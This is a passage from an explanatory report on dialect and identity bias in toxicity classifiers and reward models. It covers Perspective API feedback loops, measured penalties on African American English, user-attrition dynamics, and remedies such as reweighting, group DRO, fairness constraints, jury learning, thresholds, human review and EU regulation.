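Perspective's errors can also enter a new classifier through its input. *Toxic Bias* (2023) gives the example of a hate-speech classifier for English, German and Hindi that used Perspective's scores as features. Perspective tends to rate German as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and the new classifier could learn the same tendency even if people had labelled all its training examples correctly.

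Perspective's grades were also unstable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), researchers rescored a standard set of prompts for language models. Perspective had rated about 22,000 of the prompts toxic when the set was released, and the new count was about half that. The change was enough to alter the ranking of 37 language models. An apparent improvement in a new model could therefore come from a change in Perspective.

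No one knows how far these loops have spread Perspective's errors. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search. They count each paper in only one category, so their counts don't show how many developers used Perspective both to filter and to grade a model. Welbl and colleagues did both, but they found the problem because they also asked people.

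### Reward models

After pretraining, developers often use a reward model to improve a language model's answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which annotators have marked the better one. It then scores new answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model that misjudges a dialect could therefore affect every model that learns from its scores.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE using ten grammar rules and ten rules for spellings that reflect pronunciation. A translation that keeps the meaning should not change which answer is better. On the standard versions, the models chose the preferred answer 78% of the time on average. On the AAE versions, accuracy fell by one to seven percentage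 points, about four on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

The errors made the models too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one reward model preferred the answer that refused, but when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the answer that gave a number. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another model preferred a sympathetic answer, but it preferred a refusal when the answers were in AAE.

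Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matching texts in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the machine-translated AAE lower than the standard versions. On 2,365 pairs written by people, however, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because they were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models do not normally score. But the contrast suggests that the artificial translations may partly explain the lower scores. AAE speakers had rated the spelling rules' output as only moderately natural, at 3.01 out of 5. Adding random typing errors to the standard versions, as Kim and colleagues did with their image prompts, would help to separate a penalty for AAE from a penalty for unusual spelling.

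The reward models also scored answers in standard English higher when the prompt was in AAE. This is not necessarily a fault, because in one study that Mire and colleagues cite, AAE speakers rated a chatbot that answered in AAE as less desirable than one that used standard English. The fall in accuracy is a clearer problem, since users want the better answer in either dialect. Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of AAE in the preference data may partly explain the fall, but they did not retrain a reward model with more AAE to test this.

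Finished language models show a similar preference in tests on real tweets. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open-weight models the first part of a tweet in AAE and a choice of endings. The models tended to prefer the ending in standard English. When they classified the sentiment of 17,479 tweets, they gave the AAE version and its standard translation different labels in 15% to 53% of cases. Some of these differences may come from changes in meaning during translation. The study tested only finished models, so it cannot show whether pretraining text, reward models or something else caused the preference.

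### When users leave

People's reactions can also carry a skew from one model to the next. Hashimoto and colleagues, whose simulation ended with one of two equal groups almost gone from the data, describe the change from round to round with a simple rule:

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

The toy problem from the section on learning shows how this works. The right answer is −1 for group A and 1 for group B, and the model gives everyone the average. Suppose a user's chance of leaving is a quarter of the squared distance between the model's answer and the right answer for their group, which equals the square of the other group's share. In each round, 1,000 new users join each group and the developers retrain the model.

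| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | A's chance of leaving | B's chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,200 | 3,800 | 47.5% | 23% | 28% |
| 5 | 4,630 | 3,420 | 42.5% | 18% | 33% |
| 10 | 5,980 | 2,500 | 29.5% | 9% | 50% |
| 15 | 9,180 | 1,480 | 13.9% | 2% | 74% |
| 20 | 13,510 | 1,210 | 8.2% | 1% | 84% |

With exactly 4,000 users in each group, a quarter of each would leave each round, newcomers would replace them, and nothing would change. A small lead for group A is enough to upset this balance. The company might not notice anything wrong, because the share of all users who leave falls from 25% to 8% per round while group B collapses.

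Hashimoto and colleagues prove that even two equal groups with equal losses can become unequal in this way. This happens if improving the model for one group makes it enough worse for the other, given how strongly people react to errors. If one rule suits both groups, the loop never starts. High turnover can also stop it. If another 40% of each group left every round for unrelated reasons, the equal numbers of newcomers would gradually restore the balance.

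Researchers have modelled this loop, but the evidence so far does not show it happening on a social network. Hashimoto and colleagues cite feedback loops in predictive policing and credit markets, but they say only that badly served users might leave systems that retrain on user data. They tested their remedy on a text-autocompletion task with paid workers. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) is also theoretical. It assumes, for example, that people keep using a voice-recognition service if it identifies them correctly and keep applying to a lender if it approves them. Social network users may stay on a platform that treats them badly because their friends are there.

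In moderation, losing users from a group could also harm the members who stay. Suppose a reclaimed slur appears in 1,000 harmless posts by members of the group and 1,000 abusive posts by outsiders. If half the members leave and the outsiders stay, harmless posts fall from 50% of the examples to 33%. A classifier retrained on these posts would be more likely to treat the word as a sign of abuse, and the remaining members would have more posts removed.

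A dialect can also become rarer in the training data while its speakers keep using the product. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which some AAE speakers said they switched to standard English before using a chatbot or voice-recognition system because they expected better results. The company's next model would then have fewer examples of AAE to learn from, and counting users would not reveal the change.

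## Ways to reduce the penalty

Collecting more text in a dialect that is disappearing from the training data helps if the classifier lacks good examples of it. It helps much less if annotators mislabel the new examples too, and not at all if the platform's threshold or written rule causes the penalty.

| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples from a group | More examples, or more weight on existing ones | Correct labels |
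| Harmless examples missing | Reweighting or a fairness constraint | An estimate of what is missing, or similar base rates |
| Biased labels | Relabelling, or a different choice of annotators | People who understand the posts |
| Scores too high for one group | A separate threshold | Knowledge of the group at the moment of decision |
| Missing context | Human review and appeal | Reviewers who can see the context |

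### Collecting more examples

Random sampling from small groups takes a lot of work. If one web page in 900 is in AAE, finding 1,000 such pages at random means going through about 900,000. Searching for typical words is quicker, but searching for slurs and swear words produces a collection skewed in the same way as the 2017 tweets.

Collecting data can also harm the group. To find out whether gay users are scarce in its data, a company has to record or guess who is gay, and such a list is dangerous in countries that prosecute gay people. Users who wrote for friends may not want strangers to label their posts. In 2019 Google was collecting face scans to make face recognition work better on dark skin. It suspended the project after the New York Daily News reported that contractors had targeted homeless Black people, some of whom did not know what they were agreeing to.

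Developers can avoid the worst of this by paying volunteers who know what their writing will be used for, although volunteers may not write like everyone else in their group. Developers can sometimes avoid identifying anyone by choosing texts for their content, as Dixon and colleagues did with encyclopedia passages.

### Giving a group more weight

Reweighting multiplies the loss on a group's examples. If group B supplies 1,000 of 10,000 examples, a weight of nine gives it as much influence as group A. Balanced sampling has the same effect on average by drawing B's examples more often. Neither method adds information, so they can't always prevent errors. In the marker-word example, giving the two groups equal total weight would make the weighted share of marked posts that are harmful exactly 50%. Flagging all marked posts and flagging none would then be equally good rules, and either would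 fail one of the groups.

Balancing works better when the classifier relies on a misleading shortcut and the text contains better evidence. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) used 269,038 of the forum comments released by Borkan and colleagues. Of the comments that mentioned an identity, 16.4% were toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. Idrissi's team sorted the comments into four groups, by whether they mentioned an identity and whether they were toxic, and drew equally from each. Half of the comments were then toxic whether or not they mentioned an identity, so a mention no longer predicted toxicity.

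They compared this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm for it:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random, then an example from it, and calculate the loss.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(s × loss), where s is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
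4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and s is 0.01. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would rise from 50% to 69% after each group has had 100 turns. In practice, the second group's loss falls as training gives it more weight, and the weights settle.

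| Training method | Accuracy for the worst-served of the four groups |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.3% |
| Equal sampling of toxic and harmless comments | 67.5% |
| Equal sampling of the four groups | 72.0% |
| Discarding comments until the groups are equal | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 69.9% |

Discarding comments removed 81% of the data, leaving only about 51,000 comments, yet the classifier's results for its worst-served group improved. Group DRO, which combines even sampling with extra weight for whichever group has the highest loss, did no better than the simpler methods, apparently because even sampling was enough here. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of each component in their filter with 21 dialect prompts. Balanced sampling cut the gap in false positive rates from 5.24 to 3.00 points, and adding the worst-group objective reduced it only slightly further, to 2.93.

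Adjusting the weights matters more when groups should not have equal shares. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, Idrissi and colleagues measured 78.0% for group DRO and 69.6% for equal sampling. Sagawa and colleagues found that equal sampling could do worse than ordinary training on this task, apparently because it overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO, by contrast, reduces a group's relative weight once that group's loss is low.

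Group DRO also fails if the model memorises its training examples, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is no worst group to help. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which 1,387 showed blond men. Accuracy for the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. After they added a strong penalty for complicated rules, that accuracy was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with group DRO.

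Repeating a few examples many times encourages the same memorisation. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that when they balanced only the toxic and harmless labels, early gains for the worst group could disappear during long training. Stopping early helped, but developers need a way to choose when to stop. When Idrissi and colleagues chose among their trained models without group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer who can afford to record groups for only a few thousand posts should therefore use those posts for testing.

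### What a better ranking can hide

A better fairness score does not guarantee fewer wrongful removals. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained classifiers on 160,000 of the same forum comments. The table shows results for comments that mention gay or lesbian people. BPSN AUC measures how reliably toxic comments that don't mention the group score above harmless comments that do.

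| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| Average score of harmless comments | 0.167 | 0.076 | 0.189 |
| Harmless comments scoring above 0.9 | 0% | 6.4% | 3.2% |

Reweighting lowered the scores of most of the harmless comments but pushed a few to the top of the scale. A platform that removed everything above 0.9 would have wrongly removed none of these comments before reweighting and 6.4% after it. That is only about six comments out of 94, but the same thing happened with comments that mention white people, where the share rose from 0.5% (one comment) to 10.4% (about 19).

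Both methods also made the classifiers more likely to score a group's toxic comments too low. With reweighting, the BNSP AUC for comments about women, which falls when this happens, dropped from 0.954 to 0.852. The classifiers mostly lowered a group's scores relative to those of other comments, without getting better at separating toxic from harmless comments within each group.

Developers who use a language model can search for a better prompt instead of retraining the model, but small gains are easy to misread. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines searches that pick the prompt with the highest accuracy for the worst group. On the forum comments, the gain was no larger than picking the best of many prompts would produce by chance. In a test across languages, accuracy for Amharic improved, but the worst-group accuracy did not reflect this because another language had become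 the worst. None of the four gains for particular groups carried over to either of two other models.

### Recovering a rule from incomplete data

Sometimes harmless examples are missing for a systematic reason, such as when data collection starts from user reports. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint called equal opportunity can then make a classifier more accurate. In moderation, this constraint means leaving up the same share of harmless posts in both groups.

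Suppose the best possible rule would leave up 900 posts from group A and 100 from group B, and that 20% of these are harmful. Now suppose four fifths of B's harmless posts are missing from the training data.

| Posts that the best rule leaves up | Harmless in the data | Harmful in the data | Errors if left up | Errors if all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 | 180 | 180 | 720 |
| Group B | 16 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

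Ordinary training would flag all of B's posts, because that makes four fewer errors. Under the constraint, a classifier that flags all of B's harmless posts must also flag all of A's harmless posts, which adds 540 errors. The best rule therefore makes 536 fewer errors than this classifier. It also satisfies the constraint on the incomplete data, because losing posts at random does not change the share of B's harmless posts that it leaves up.

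For the general result, let r be B's share of the population, e the error rate of the best rule, h and a the shares of B's harmless and abusive posts that stay in the data, and m the share of the remaining harmless posts that annotators mislabel as harmful. The constraint recovers the best rule if

(1−r)(1−2e) + r[(1−e)h(1−2m) − ea] > 0

(1−r)(1−2e) + r[(1−e)a − eh(1−2m)] > 0

The first condition rules out flagging everything, and the second rules out flagging nothing. With r = 0.1, e = 0.2, h = 0.2, a = 1 and m = 0, the first expression equals 0.536, which is the 536 errors above divided by 1,000 posts. If B makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule misclassifies fewer than a quarter of posts, both conditions hold no matter how many posts are missing or mislabelled, as long as some correctly labelled ones remain.

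Other remedies recover the best rule less often:

| Remedy | Harmless posts missing | Harmless posts mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions |
| Equal false positive and miss rates | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
| Reweighting to match A's harmless share | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalising miss rates across groups backfires when labels are wrong. If annotators label a harmless post as abusive, a classifier that correctly leaves it up is counted as missing abuse, so the constraint pushes the classifier to repeat the annotators' mistake.

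The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can tell the groups apart, equal base rates, and a best rule that is equally accurate for both groups and whose errors are spread evenly over the posts. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that the two conditions are both necessary and sufficient under these assumptions. They then relax the requirement of evenly spread errors while still assuming equal base rates. They also extend the result to arbitrary data if the best rule is already fair and outperforms the alternatives by a large enough margin.

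In moderation, the assumption most likely to fail is that annotators make mistakes at random. Suppose B has 1,000 harmless posts, 500 of which contain a reclaimed slur, and annotators mark those 500 as harmful. A classifier that flags only the posts with the slur has a false positive rate of zero according to the labels. If A's rate is also zero, the classifier satisfies the constraint while flagging half of B's harmless posts.

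A developer also has to choose which measure to equalise across groups. In *Fairly Accurate*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2025) train a model to detect which groups a post is about with equal accuracy for each group. They show that when base rates differ, equal accuracy generally conflicts with equal error rates. For example, if both groups have a false positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%, accuracy is 96.2% for a group with a base rate of 10% but 92.6% for one with a base rate of 30%. Equalising accuracy would mean changing the error rates for at least one group.

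### Estimating what is missing

Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, drop the assumption of equal base rates. Their method needs a small unbiased sample alongside the large biased one, and compares the two:

weight for each harmless example = odds of harmless in the unbiased sample ÷ odds of harmless in the biased data

In the invented set of 50,000 posts containing "chamar", 1,000 were harmless, so the odds of a harmless post are 1 to 49. If people who know the word labelled a random sample of posts containing it and found half of them harmless, the true odds would be 1 to 1. Each harmless example should then count 49 times as much as a harmful one. This weighting corrects the proportions but doesn't add the missing variety. If 20 of the 1,000 harmless posts repeat the same joke, the joke counts as 980 posts.

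For people in several groups, the method combines one estimate per group, so it does not need a separate sample of, say, Dalit women. This assumes that membership of one group is statistically independent of membership of another, both overall and among the harmless examples. It also assumes that posts went missing at random within each group. Reports probably remove the most easily misunderstood posts from the harmless examples first, which would violate the second assumption.

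Diana and Tolbert tested the method on records of income, employment and reoffending after randomly removing favourable examples. Across 100 runs, it was nearly as accurate as a model trained on unbiased data when predicting income and employment, but fell somewhat short when predicting reoffending. The competing methods performed worse but did not have the unbiased sample, so the comparison partly measures the value of that sample.

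### Changing the labels

Reweighting the data cannot correct labels that are wrong for unrecorded reasons, and Ceccon and colleagues found that adding more mislabelled examples does not help either. Annotators have to review the posts again, preferably people who understand the dialect or the reclaimed term. They need a precise question, since even community annotators hardly agreed on whether slurs were reclaimed. The work also exposes them to abuse aimed at people like themselves, so platforms should pay them properly and limit how much they see.

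Relabelling a whole dataset is usually too expensive. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes better use of a limited number of labels. It trains a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new post, using the text and the annotator's background and past ratings. The platform's operator then specifies the make-up of a jury, such as 12 people, eight of whom speak AAE. The system repeatedly draws juries of that kind from the annotators, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions into a decision.

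The decision depends on how many seats a group gets on the jury, just as it does when seats are reserved on a panel of annotators. But the operator can change the jury without collecting new labels, and outsiders can see and criticise the choice, which is hidden in an ordinary majority vote. In Gordon and colleagues' field test, the juries that moderators chose changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

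The jurors' votes are still predictions. Demographic traits alone predict a person's labels poorly, so a jury seat labelled "AAE speaker" is only as good as the ratings that real speakers have supplied. If a group has only five annotators, giving it every seat on a simulated jury does not add a sixth person's judgement. An operator can also pick jurors for their politics, and the system will apply that choice as it would any other.

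Automatic debiasing is meant to work without new labels. In 2020 Xia and colleagues trained a hate-speech classifier against an adversary, a second model trained to predict from the classifier's internal representation whether a tweet was in AAE. They trained the classifier both to detect hate speech and to make the adversary fail. This lowered the false positive rate for AAE with little loss of accuracy.

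However, an adversary hides the dialect without correcting the labels. The classifier can still learn that "ass" is offensive, because annotators labelled thousands of tweets that way. Hiding the dialect can even do harm when a word's meaning depends on the speaker. The model in the marker-word example needed to recognise group B to stop flagging its posts. Zhou and colleagues' finding that relabelling beat the automatic methods also suggests that correcting the labels matters. The newer results from Kim and colleagues and from Surana do not overturn this, because Kim and colleagues' labels were correct from the start and Surana did not correct any.

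### Separate thresholds

A platform can change the threshold for a group without changing the classifier. In the earlier example, B's scores were 0.15 too high, so a threshold of 0.85 for B would require the same evidence as 0.7 for A. This approach suits languages, because a classifier's typical scores can differ widely between them and a platform usually knows which language a text is in.

Separate thresholds for ethnic groups are harder to justify and to operate. The platform would have to know or guess each author's ethnicity, and guesses based on dialect are often wrong. Abusers could imitate the dialect to get the more lenient threshold. Treating people differently by race may also be unlawful, even when the aim is to correct an error. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for instance, forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for different races in employment tests. That rule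 does not cover moderation, but a court might view separate moderation thresholds in a similar way.

Changing the threshold also cannot fix scores that are too high for only some of a group's posts. Surana searched for the best threshold for each identity. This only narrowed the gap in error rates between comments mentioning white people and comments mentioning no identity from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and it widened the gap for comments mentioning Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2. Most harmless comments already had low scores, and the few with very high scores had scores similar to those of real abuse.

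When harmless and abusive posts overlap in this way, a classifier that flags fewer of a group's harmless posts will also miss more of the attacks on that group. Suppose members of a group write 800 harmless posts containing a reclaimed slur, and outsiders use the same slur in 200 posts that attack the group.

| Threshold | Harmless posts flagged | False positive rate | Attacks missed | Miss rate |
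|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 | 30% | 20 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 10% | 70 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 2% | 140 | 70% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 prevents the removal of 160 harmless posts but lets through 50 more attacks. Raising it again to 0.9 prevents the removal of another 64 harmless posts but lets through another 70 attacks. The second increase makes sense only if a wrongful removal is worse than a missed attack. The people who suffer both kinds of error are better placed to judge that than the platform's engineers.

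### Review and appeal

Sending uncertain posts to human reviewers can avoid this trade-off only if the classifier tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. In Surana's tests, setting aside the least certain 30% of comments cut the ordinary classifier's error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. For comments that mentioned white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more however many comments were set aside, because the classifier was confident in many of its errors. Setting comments aside hardly helped when the classifier was trained with group DRO. A platform that adopts a fairer training method may therefore, without noticing, make human review less effective at catching errors.

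A better plan is to also review some high-confidence decisions, particularly those involving reclaimed slurs or dialects that the classifier is known to misclassify. Reviewers also need the context that the classifier lacked, such as the rest of the Argentine poem.

Appeals correct errors only for people who appeal. Suppose that in the first section's invented example, half of group A's wrongly flagged authors appealed, a fifth of group B's did, and every appeal succeeded. A's false positive rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.25% and B's from 3% to 2.4%, so B's rate would be almost ten times A's instead of six times. If the platform retrained on the successful appeals, it would also learn more about A's posts than about B's. Reviewing a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone appealed, avoids both problems.

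### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data behind "high-risk" AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how to do this. Counting how many people from each group appear in the data would not be enough to find most of the faults described here.

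The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, some biometric identification and monitoring students during tests. It does not include content moderation, so Article 10 does not normally apply to a platform's toxicity classifier. The requirements for the listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

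Article 10 also lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. EU data protection law otherwise heavily restricts this. A platform that wants to compare its error rates for Black and white users may therefore find it harder to obtain the data lawfully than a company that screens job applicants.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms, apart from small ones, to publish reports at least once a year that describe their automated moderation and include indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. They must also give users reasons for a removal and a way to complain, and may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language and assess risks to fundamental rights, including the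 right to non-discrimination.

Arabic and Hindi are not official EU languages, and the Act does not require separate figures for dialects or groups of users. A report could therefore give one accuracy figure for English and still comply, even if the classifier flagged harmless AAE several times as often as other harmless English. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study such risks.
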